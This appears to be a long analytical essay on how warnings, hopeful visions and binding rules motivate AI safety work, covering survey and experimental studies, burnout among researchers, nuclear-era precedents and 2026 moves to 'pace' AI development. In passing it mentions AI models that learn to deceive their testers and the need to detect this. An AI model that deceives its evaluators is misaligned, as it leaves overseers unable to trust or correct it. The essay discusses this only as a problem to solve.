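The survey had no control group, so Kestin and Soares could not separate the effect of the talk from that of answering the same question twice within about an hour. Listeners may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although they answered anonymously. Those who disliked the talk may also have skipped the second survey. Soares was studying the effect of his own speech. The people who came to hear it were not typical, since their estimates were already far above the 5% median in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The drop among experts came from two people.

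Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested people who would be harder to persuade. He surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers, and randomly assigned each a short text. One group read Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, another read Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, and a third read part of Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness". The control group read an ordinary magazine article about preventing misuse of AI. Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, one of which was that catastrophic risks are overstated.

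Views moved slightly towards concern, but none of the texts had a statistically significant effect. Only 87 experts continued past the reading, about 22 per text. Comparing the final answers of two groups that small would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on a five-point scale. Using the earlier answers as well would help somewhat, but Field could still have missed a useful effect.

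The experts found Russell's text the most convincing on average. One complained that a reading contained no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Field found that experts who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. He suggests that scepticism may come partly from unfamiliarity. But worried people have more reason to learn the concepts, so teaching the concepts to sceptics might change little.

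Together, the studies suggest that warnings motivate newcomers more than people who already know the arguments. That would make warnings more useful for introducing the subject than for keeping existing researchers at work.

None of the three studies shows what anyone did afterwards. An attitude measured just after a reading doesn't show whether someone will spend years working on the problem. A member of the Harvard audience could raise her estimate from 50% to 70% and go back to the same job the next morning. A fellowship programme could learn more by randomly sending potential applicants either a frightening or a hopeful invitation, counting the applications from each group, and checking two years later who was still working in the field.

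### Do warnings distract from present harms?

AlgorithmWatch suspects that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* recounts a similar complaint in a June 2023 *Nature* editorial, which told people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI posed risks today. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had similar worries. One pointed out that the wonderful stories Bostrom and others tell about superintelligence make it easy to discuss but do not make it the greatest risk.

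Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments to test whether talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. They recruited 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter. Only the last experiment asked all three questions.

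Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not lower people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms. Those ratings rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, though the third did not clearly confirm this increase.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). The third experiment found a non-significant difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction. The third experiment deserves more weight because it had more participants and each rated every statement, while those in the second rated only one of each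 type.

Participants consistently thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally, even though the catastrophes included threats to humanity's survival. Perhaps they found human extinction too unreal to rate, or took its low probability into account despite being asked not to.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but five headlines are very different from years of coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to action,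 but their main article does not report the results.

Critics are often concerned with what institutions attend to, rather than what individual voters care about. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so either could neglect present harms even if every voter still cared about them. Present harms still received some attention from government and funders after the extinction statement of May 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and the treatment of workers as well as more extreme dangers. In November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work that mostly concerned AI's present effects on society.

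The British government's AI Safety Summit, held the same month, fits the critics' account better. Three of its four discussions of risk were about extreme dangers, and the fourth was about harms to society such as unfairness and threats to democracy. The organisers said that other institutions were already dealing with present harms. Nobody knows how much money or legislation those harms would have attracted if no one had mentioned extinction. But extinction did not push everything else off the agenda in 2023, contrary to the strongest version of the critics' complaint.

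### Imagining a better society

Fewer experiments have tested hopeful visions. Julian Fernando and colleagues published one of the main tests, "Functions of Utopia", in 2018. They examined whether thinking about an ideal society might make people want to change their own society, make them more critical of it, or let them escape from it into fantasy. In their first study, people more inclined to utopian thinking reported more of all three. In an experiment, participants prompted to think about an ideal society expressed stronger intentions to criticise and change their own.

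A further experiment suggested that the effect depended on people first imagining the better society and then comparing it with their own. Only imagining it gave them less reason to act, because it did not remind them of what stood in the way.

The content of the utopia matters too. In a 2020 follow-up, "Greens or Space Invaders", Fernando and colleagues compared an ecological utopia, where people live simply and close to nature, with a science-fiction one full of advanced technology. The ecological utopia did more to make people want to change society. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to motivate the public with visions of superintelligence, although AI researchers may well respond differently. All of these experiments measured intentions, and none was about AI.

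Gabriele Oettingen, who developed the idea of comparing a wish with present reality, has also studied what happens when people only dream. In a 2002 study, she and Doris Mayer asked university graduates how they imagined their job search. Two years later, those with the most positive daydreams had sent fewer applications, received fewer offers and earned less, while those who had expected to succeed did better. The study did not assign daydreams at random, but it suggests that expecting to succeed is quite different from enjoying the thought of success.

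Good news can also make people relax. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found in 2016 that messages about progress in cutting carbon emissions weakened people's motivation to help, apparently because climate change seemed less of a threat. As in the game with ten people, they may also have felt less needed. So a researcher who wants to give colleagues hope might do better to describe a problem they could solve than to tell them the field is doing well.

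### The case for existential hope

The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord introduced the term "existential hope" in a 2015 paper. They borrowed the word "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who used it for a sudden happy turn in a story. An existential eucatastrophe is an event after which the future has much more expected value than before, and existential hope is the chance of such an event.

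Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of a future worth 100 units and otherwise gets nothing, so the expected value is 10. A discovery that raised the chance to 80% would raise the expected value to 80, which would count as a eucatastrophe. The discovery might be a reliable way to prevent an AI takeover. By this definition, the same work can both reduce existential risk and advance existential hope.

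The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit founded in 1986 to promote nanotechnology and other emerging technologies, now runs a programme on existential hope. Its staff publish interviews about good futures and encourage people to design them in detail. They and other supporters of this approach think people need something to work towards, because avoiding extinction doesn't settle what kind of world should follow. They also expect hopeful visions to attract talented people who would find a purely defensive mission depressing, and to give rival countries a shared goal.

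The public is arguably afraid enough of AI already. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, while 16% were more excited than concerned. Another warning may add little to that concern. But the survey doesn't show that excited people would do more for safety, and some would probably just want AI sooner.

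The usual objection is that imagining pleasant futures weakens urgency, and the studies by Oettingen and Mayer and by Hornsey and Fielding give it some support. Supporters of existential hope can respond by including the obstacles in their visions. Fernando and colleagues' results suggest that a story about AI curing Alzheimer's disease would motivate people more if it also explained which safety problems remained unsolved and who was working on them.

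Hope about the destination is also different from efficacy. A student may imagine a wonderful world with superintelligence and still think she can't affect whether it happens. A colleague who expects the future to be ordinary at best may be sure that his research will help prevent a disaster. The health evidence gives more reason to expect work from the colleague. Warnings and hopeful visions can both provide efficacy if they include a task the reader could do, but neither has to include one.

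A more serious problem for AI safety is that a hopeful vision can lead people to oppose slowing AI down. A reader with a sick parent might finish Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" hoping for a cure. She would want the safety research finished quickly, but might well oppose a pause like the one Lifland and colleagues urged.

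## How commitment lasts for years, and what it costs people

A warning or a hopeful vision might persuade someone to join the AI safety field, but she will then spend most of her time on ordinary tasks such as fixing code, reading papers and drafting briefings. She may do this for years without learning whether it has made anyone safer. Organisational researchers have studied how people connect routine work to a distant goal, though mostly where the goal was much clearer.

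### The Moon landing and the daily work behind it

Leaders often try to motivate employees by talking about the organisation's highest aims, which makes work more meaningful for some employees but dispirits others. Carton (2018), in *I'm Not Mopping the Floors, I'm Putting a Man on the Moon*, offers an explanation. An aim such as advancing science inspires people because it is broad and has no end date, but people cope best with daily tasks that are small and have deadlines. The grander the aim, the harder it is for someone wiring a circuit to see how her work contributes to it, and the comparison may even make that work look duller.

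Carton searched archives from the 1960s to find out how NASA's leaders had dealt with this problem, and identified four steps that President Kennedy took. Kennedy first cut down the number of NASA's aims, which included national prestige and better technology, and concentrated on advancing science. He then turned people's attention to one concrete objective, landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home safely before the end of the decade.

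The next step was to set milestones. In Project Mercury NASA would put a single astronaut into orbit, in Gemini pairs of astronauts would practise skills such as docking with another spacecraft, and in Apollo a crew would go to the Moon. An engineer could see which of these flights needed the part she was working on. Finally, Kennedy tied the landing to the larger aim. He recalled the mountaineer George Mallory, who wanted to climb Everest because it was there, and said that space was there too. Without this step, employees might have worked hard to meet the deadline but lost sight of why it mattered.

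When NASA workers felt the strongest connection between their daily work and the agency's larger goals, someone who built electrical circuits might say she was putting a man on the Moon, or even advancing science. The best-known example is a janitor who supposedly told Kennedy that he was putting a man on the Moon. Stanford Social Innovation Review calls the quote apocryphal, but Carton found several NASA workers who had said much the same thing.

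Carton chose NASA after reading a book in which former employees described an unusually strong connection to its goals. Because he studied a success, his work can't show how often the same steps fail. NASA's staff also had other reasons to work hard. The agency received more than 4% of the federal budget at its peak, and many Americans badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union. Kennedy did too, and he told NASA's administrator in a recorded meeting in November 1962 that he was "not that interested in space".

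### Vivid pictures and few values

Four years earlier, Carton, Murphy and Clark, in *A (Blurry) Vision of the Future*, had tested which kinds of message help people work towards the same goal. They expected leaders to do best by describing a vivid picture of the future and stating only a few values. If a toy company's leader talks about making children laugh, employees will probably all imagine a similar scene, whereas "customer enjoyment" could mean many things. A long list of values lets people interpret even a clear picture differently. In a hospital that lists both efficiency and quality, for example, a doctor might write hasty instructions to be efficient, while a nurse needs detailed ones to give good care.

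Of the 332 short-term acute care hospitals in California, 151 had a vision statement on their websites. Two coders rated how strong a mental image the words in each statement produced. One statement described donors telling friends and neighbours that their gifts were among the best decisions they had ever made. Another expressed only the hospital's hope to "distinguish itself for its achievement of excellence in quality outcomes".

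Ninety-two of the hospitals also had full data on how many heart attack patients stayed out of hospital for 30 days after going home, which depends partly on how well doctors and nurses coordinate. As Carton and colleagues had predicted, vivid language was associated with better results when hospitals listed few values, and the advantage shrank as the number of values rose.

Well-run hospitals might simply write better vision statements, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which 62 groups of full-time employees played the staff of a toy company. Some members designed toys and sent instructions electronically, and others interpreted the instructions and obtained the materials. Groups again did better with a vivid vision and few values, apparently because their members shared a more similar idea of the goal and coordinated better. In practice, leaders tended to offer abstract visions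 and too many values.

These results concern how well people work together. Neither the hospital study nor the experiment tested whether a vivid vision keeps people in a job longer. The NASA study is more relevant to lasting commitment, but its evidence is weaker.

### A field without a Moon landing

AI safety has no equivalent of the Moon landing in July 1969, when anyone watching television could tell that NASA had succeeded. OpenAI's Superalignment team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence, but experts would probably have disagreed about whether it had done so. People who want an international halt and people who want to build helpful AI systems even have incompatible ideas of success. The work may also never end, since a company that made one system safe would have to do it again for the next.

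Milestones are also hard to set, because nobody has a plan for superintelligence that shows which steps are necessary. NASA's engineers knew that astronauts had to learn docking because the plan for Apollo required two spacecraft to meet in orbit around the Moon. An AI researcher might get much better at reading the internal workings of language models and later find that this doesn't help with the systems that matter most.

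An individual organisation can still choose a concrete objective. A campaign group could aim to pass a law that requires outside audits of AI companies, and a laboratory could aim to build a test that reliably detects models trained to deceive. Employees could then see what a phone call or an experiment was for. The connection between the law or the test and human survival would remain uncertain, though. A leader who presents it as certain may get more work out of people at first, but risks losing their trust later.

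The hospital study suggests that groups should also be careful about how many things they promise. If a group promises to prevent extinction, protect workers and keep its country ahead of China, its staff may work toward different goals. Success is also hard to depict vividly, because a world that avoids catastrophe looks ordinary. A small scene, such as an engineer telling a powerful AI system to shut down and watching it comply, might work better than a grand one.

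### Carrying on under poor odds

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the views of about 125 alignment researchers in spring 2024, nearly all recruited through a post on LessWrong. Most did not think that alignment research was on track to solve the problem, or that existing projects covered the plausible approaches well. Berg and his colleagues work at AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches to alignment, and they took the result as support for doing so.

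The researchers were most excited about interpretability and about tests of what AI models can do. Berg and colleagues suspect this is because people can make tangible, measurable progress in these areas. If so, researchers wanted milestones like NASA's, even without knowing whether these led to the right goal. Only about 40% of the sample had been involved in the field for two years or more, so the survey provides little evidence about what keeps people going for a decade.

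The survey describes the field as it was in 2024. Since then the field has grown and AI systems have become far more capable. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders and thinkers on existential risk answered a different question, about the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%, and the average was 34%. Someone who says 25% thinks humanity will probably avoid both outcomes, so people can believe that alignment research is going badly without believing that catastrophe is likely.

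Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic. On 1 April 2022 he announced on LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". He thought humanity had almost no chance of surviving superintelligence, and proposed that people should help humanity fail with more dignity instead of trying to feel hopeful. Readers could treat the post as an April Fools' joke, but he argued for it at length.

In Yudkowsky's scheme, people earn dignity by improving humanity's odds of survival, *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of survival. Each doubling of the odds earns one "bit" of dignity. Raising the probability from 1% to 2% earns about one bit. Raising it from 50% to 51% earns only 0.06 bits, although each change saves 80 million of today's eight billion people on average.

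Yudkowsky chose this scale because he expects the chance of success to follow an S-shaped curve, where a lot of work near the bottom barely changes the probability. The same work appears as steady progress when measured in bits. Measuring in bits may help a pessimist keep going, but it is a poor way to choose between projects. A funder who wants to save as many lives as possible should value the two improvements equally.

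Yudkowsky also wanted to prevent two mistakes that desperate people make. Someone who expects to lose may feel free to try an unethical scheme, although such schemes usually fail and make things worse. Others plan as though the problem were easier than they believe it is. He warned that people who allow themselves one convenient assumption soon add another, and end up working on problems in a world that doesn't exist.

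Within days, Jeffrey Ladish, worried that talk of dying with dignity would sound like giving up, replied on LessWrong that people should "play to your outs". In card games, an out is a card that could still win a losing game, and a good player plans around drawing one. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, takes a similar approach. She lets herself feel sad about the possible worlds where nothing she did would help, but acts as if she lived in one where her actions could.

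Ladish and Yudkowsky disagree less than their slogans suggest. A researcher's work can only matter if the problem is solvable, so it makes sense for her to plan for that case. But it's a mistake for her to also assume that alignment is easy or that superintelligence is 20 years away just because her favourite project would otherwise be useless.

### Guilt, craft and company

In "Replacing Guilt", a series of essays from the mid-2010s, Soares addressed the many readers who worked hard mainly because they felt bad when they stopped. He encouraged them to notice when they told themselves they "should" do something, set the obligation aside and ask what they wanted to happen. After this exercise, someone who cares about preventing a catastrophe still has a reason to work, but can drop the tasks she was doing only out of guilt.

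He also argued that rest is part of the work. There will always be more to do, so anyone who waits to finish before resting will never rest. In another essay he advised readers not to let their mood depend on how bad the world is, because being constantly grim doesn't make a person better at improving it.

This advice is in tension with the sense of duty that Benford's disarmament activists appealed to. Such a duty remains whether or not the work succeeds, which may be why a respondent to a 2026 survey wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough". Soares's alternative avoids this problem, but apparently nobody has tested whether people who adopt it stay in the field longer.

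Many people probably carry on for more ordinary reasons. They enjoy the mathematics, like their colleagues and want to finish what they started. The psychology writer Spencer Greenberg, Rodriguez's guest on the podcast, mentions wanting to be a good member of a community and being drawn to the intellectual challenge of alignment. These motives don't depend on the odds of survival, so bad news about AI need not weaken them. But they can keep someone happily working on an interesting problem after the work has stopped being useful.

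A doctoral student in organisational psychology at Boston College set out to interview current and former AI safety researchers about how they find meaning and motivation despite obstacles such as a lack of feedback and a sense of doom. No results appear to be public, so claims about what keeps researchers going still rest mostly on essays and anecdotes.

### What the work costs

There is more evidence about strain. In 2026, Greenberg's organisation, Clearer Thinking, invited people working on problems such as existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and global health to describe the psychological challenges of their work. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, and Rodriguez (2026) puts the overall number at about 80. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

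| Challenge | Respondents who reported it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a fear of secretly not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Depression or hopelessness | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death, their own or other people's | 22% |

The median respondent chose six challenges from the list. 52% said these problems made them at least moderately less effective, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

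The survey probably overstates how common the problem is. Clearer Thinking advertised it as a survey about psychological challenges, so people who had them had more reason to take part. Even a random sample of 80 would give the 45% figure a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The respondents also worked on several causes, and the published results do not separate AI safety from the rest. On the other hand, people too exhausted to fill in a survey will be missing from it. The invitation included people who had left, but they were less likely to see it.

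Considering leaving is also different from leaving. One newcomer to a Bay Area programme in 2026 arrived fairly sure they would make a major life change to work on AI safety, but burned out quickly and went back towards a more conventional career. Nobody knows how common such cases are, because organisations count the people they bring in much more carefully than those they lose.

Therapists told Rodriguez that many of their clients alternate between working as hard as they can and collapsing. One respondent described swinging from frantic work to deep burnout and procrastination. Rodriguez herself decided to have a child, but says she first had to grieve for the part of her that believed an 80-hour week was the most moral way to live.

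Greenberg disagrees with people who feel that constant alarm is the correct response to the danger. He compares them to an Olympic athlete who trains at full effort every day and gets injured. He suggests that people imagine a dial that controls how much fear they feel, and ask where they would set it. Rodriguez said she would turn hers down a long way but not to zero.

Greenberg also thinks that following every piece of AI news can keep people afraid. He has a friend who flies regularly but checks the weather obsessively and cancels if it looks bad, so the friend never learns that flying is safe even when he hasn't checked. Superintelligence, unlike flying, may really be dangerous, but reading one more alarming post rarely reduces the danger, and most such posts only remind people of a danger they already knew about.

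Several respondents said their anxiety fell once they started doing something about the problem, and a couple complained that the survey had no option for saying the work had improved their mental health. This fits the research on efficacy, although people who felt worse after starting may have left before the survey.

People who had tried various remedies found therapy, medication and talking to friends and family the most helpful. Respondents advised newcomers to act on early signs such as poor sleep, and to keep friends outside the field, which may also protect their judgement. These are personal reports, not trial results.

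### High stakes or insecure jobs?

People in the field disagree about what causes the strain. One explanation is that the stakes make the work unusually distressing. If an extra hour might reduce the chance of extinction, it is hard to justify going home. A programme manager who has worked with many people in AI safety suspects that this pressure burns out even people who do not work especially long hours.

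Sceptics reply that this explanation is flattering, and that young, ambitious people in competitive jobs often feel much the same. They compare the 2026 survey with research on early-career academics. The figures below for academics come from *Nature* surveys of 6,320 PhD students in 2019 and 7,600 postdoctoral researchers in 2020, a study of 302 Australian PhD students, and a meta-analysis on PhD students' mental health.

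| Problem | 2026 survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Overwork | 68% had difficulty switching off | 49% of PhD students reported a long-hours culture |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% of Australian PhD students had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Depression | 29%, including hopelessness | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving science over work-related mental health concerns |

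The questions differ too much to show which group is worse off. For example, it is easier to tick "imposter syndrome" on a list than to meet a threshold for frequent imposter thoughts. But academics in the table report similar problems without the prospect of extinction, which makes it hard to argue that the strain in AI safety must come from that prospect.

Defenders of the first explanation answer that academia is known for low pay and few permanent jobs, whereas AI safety has plenty of money, so if people in AI safety are just as unhappy, something else must be troubling them. This would be a good argument if their jobs were secure, but many are not. Organisers of training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026, while AI safety organisations had roughly 1,100 full-time staff in 2025. Many fellowships last only a few months, so the numbers aren't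 directly comparable, but temporary work is a large part of the field.

Many people also go from one temporary post to another. Of 647 people who had completed one of nine AI safety fellowships, 21.5% had done another at some point. MATS, a large fellowship for alignment researchers, has recently accepted between 4% and 7% of applicants, and about three-quarters of its fellows go on to an extension of six to twelve months. MATS followed one group of 18 for five months after their extension. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed.

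Judging by the survey, insecure jobs probably account for much of the strain, but the stakes seem to matter too. Imposter syndrome, one of the most common complaints, seems to have more to do with competition than with extinction. Fear of death and hopelessness, which one would sooner expect from people contemplating the end of humanity, were much less common. Guilt was also common, however, and is easier to explain by the moral importance of the work.

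The two causes may also make each other worse. Someone who thinks the next three years will decide humanity's future will find six months of job applications especially painful. A better study would compare people with similar views about the risk but different kinds of contract, and people with similar contracts but different views.

The answer affects what organisations should do. If insecure jobs are the main cause, funders could help by offering longer contracts. If the stakes are the main cause, people may need therapists who understand their fears and don't try to talk them out of beliefs they have examined carefully. Employers can't simply persuade staff that the work matters less, because many of them joined the field out of the same belief that makes it hard to rest.

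MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni still work in AI safety. The figure is encouraging, but it includes people in temporary posts, and most alumni finished too recently to show whether they will stay for ten years.

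## What narratives add to technical and political work

Narratives can get a problem onto the political agenda, make it respectable to talk about, and give groups that distrust each other a reason to meet. They can't replace the work of making AI safer, which remains to be done even if people stay in the field for ten years. If a model has learned to deceive its testers, somebody has to find a way to detect the deception. Companies also need a way to check whether a rival is keeping a promise to slow down.

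### Goodwill and binding rules

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues measured how far goodwill alone protects later generations. Each generation of five players shared a pool of 100 units, from which each player could take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next generation. If they took more, all later players got nothing. After each generation, there was an 80% chance that another would follow. Later players could not reward or punish earlier ones, so a selfish player had no reason to hold back.

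Even so, 68% of players took ten units or fewer, which was a fair share. But only four of the 18 games that continued to a second generation still had a full pool, because in most groups a greedy minority had emptied it. No pool was still full by the fourth generation.

In another version, the players voted on how much to take and each received the median vote. All 20 pools survived. Hauser and colleagues then tried a vote that bound only three of the five players, which worked much less well. In simulations using the players' real choices, 84% of pools were still full after 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5% when it bound only three.

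The binding vote also made players more cooperative, with 88% choosing a fair share or less, perhaps because they no longer feared that others would take advantage of them. A rough calculation can separate the effect of this extra cooperation from the effect of the rule. It assumes that cooperative players always choose ten units, the others always choose 20, and all decide independently. The pool then survives without a vote only if all five players cooperate, but with a binding vote it survives if at least three do.

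| Players who cooperate | Rule | Pool survives one generation | Pool survives four generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | Each player decides | 15% | Less than 0.1% |
| 88% | Each player decides | 53% | 8% |
| 68% | Binding vote | 81% | 43% |
| 88% | Binding vote | 99% | 94% |

Binding the original players with a vote helps much more than persuading another 20% of them to cooperate, so a movement that relies on inspiring people without changing the rules is using the less effective method. But a vote only helps if most voters want to save the pool. If 40% of players cooperated, a binding vote would save it less than a third of the time. Stories might therefore be most useful for building the majority that adopts a rule. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics leaves open whether the vote made more players feel responsible for the future or only gave confidence to those who already did.

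The experiment was a game with small payoffs and did not involve AI. The players all knew the limit was 50 units, and the experimenters applied the vote automatically. With AI, however, nobody knows how capable a system can safely become, and governments would have to catch companies that cheated. Hauser and colleagues compare their partly binding vote to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. A voluntary promise by AI companies is weaker still, since any of them can drop it.

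### What the nuclear scientists achieved

Scientists have tried before to warn about a technology they were building. In June 1945 a committee chaired by James Franck at the atomic bomb project's Chicago laboratory sent the US government a report predicting that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and spoil the chance of international control. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island first. Four senior scientists advising the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war. The committee was right about the arms race but did not change the decision.

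After the war the scientists could take their case to the public. Some of them founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and many campaigned against a bill that would have given the military a large say in atomic research. In 1946, Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission instead. Historians often count this as the movement's clearest early success. Efforts to establish international control failed, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections or on when the Americans would give up their bombs.

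The *Bulletin* introduced its Doomsday Clock in 1947, with midnight standing for catastrophe. The clock is good at getting the subject into newspapers, but it is a poor measure of danger. The artist Martyl Langsdorf set the hands at seven minutes to midnight mainly because it looked good. The editors moved them to three minutes after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, and back to 12 minutes after the 1963 test ban. They left the hands alone during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which was over before they could react.

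In 1955, Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein asked people to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". Their idea of a common danger gave 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War a reason to meet in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957. Much of what they and their successors discussed was technical, including how to tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, Soviet and American scientists proposed sealed automatic stations to record tremors, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev soon offered to accept three of them.

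The two governments still could not agree on inspections. Khrushchev offered two or three a year, while the Americans wanted at least seven. The 1963 treaty therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It let underground testing continue, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

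Scholars disagree about how much credit the movement deserves. The historian Lawrence Wittner attributes much of the progress to public protest, while the political scientist Matthew Evangelista stresses contacts between Soviet and Western scientists. Events mattered too. In 1954 fallout from an American test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, researchers later found radioactive strontium in children's teeth, and the missile crisis frightened both leaders. The movement had already proposed an end to testing when events made governments want one. The chemist Linus Pauling and more than 9,000 other scientists had petitioned for it by 1958, but the treaty came only after the crisis.

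Fiction seems to have had less effect than its fame suggests. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, on 20 November 1983. Researchers knew the date in advance, so they could survey people before and after. The film made people think more about nuclear war but did little to change their views on arms policy. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University, for instance, found almost no shift in opinion.

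President Reagan saw the film before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He also wrote that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent, so he could take the film as support for his existing policy. In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of missiles, but by then Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power and accepted inspections. Although the diary is evidence that the film moved Reagan, it isn't evidence that the film produced the treaty.

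### From a pause to "pacing"

In a letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. No leading company paused and no government stepped in, but the letter got people around the world discussing the idea of a pause.

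Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently or deceive anyone in a significant way. He thinks studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about laboratory work, but the letter calling for a pause also asked for shared safety rules, outside audits and new regulators, and people could have started on all of these while the models were weak.

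By the summer of 2026, companies were behaving differently. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 19 August 2026) compared the leading developers to racing drivers under a yellow flag, who slow down and do not overtake. The companies had no formal agreement, but the White House was planning to vet the strongest models before release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry body to test them. People were already using the phrase "pacing the frontier".

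Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic knowledge. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he suggested that slowing the AI race might require agreements between rival labs or a temporary ban on some advances. He also wrote that executives toned down their fears in public.

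Jacob Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic stock, which made him more believable than someone who gives up nothing by signing a statement. But he told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety, so his post was mainly evidence of what people inside the companies believed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Employees rarely say this about their own company, and it is probably easier after a colleague has spoken out.

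Amodei published his essay four days after the resignation. By pacing he means giving companies enough time to make each model safe, with outsiders to check, and not a halt to training. He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
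- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and that Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that Anthropic committed itself only to being watched. Everything that would slow development depended on others, including the US government, which would have to waive the competition laws that stop rivals from making such agreements.

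On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and has no legal force. The companies were like players in the goods experiment who had said how much they meant to take but were not bound by a vote.

### Developments since October

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to measure the pace of AI development. In *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, Kahn (2026) presents this measure as a possible basis for a coordinated slowdown. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower scores are better. Companies would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

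Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) gives OpenAI's scores as 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. Standard perplexity cannot fall below 1, so these figures must be on a related scale, such as its logarithm. Companies would have to agree on the scale and the test texts before they could compare scores. They would also need a way to trust each other's numbers. Pachocki did not propose a first limit, and better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score. His proposal is still better than a general call for caution, because it gives engineers something specific to improve.

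On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which suggests that a short delay need not alarm investors, though share prices move for many reasons. Smaller research projects at the company continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), so the delay will slow its progress by less than six weeks.

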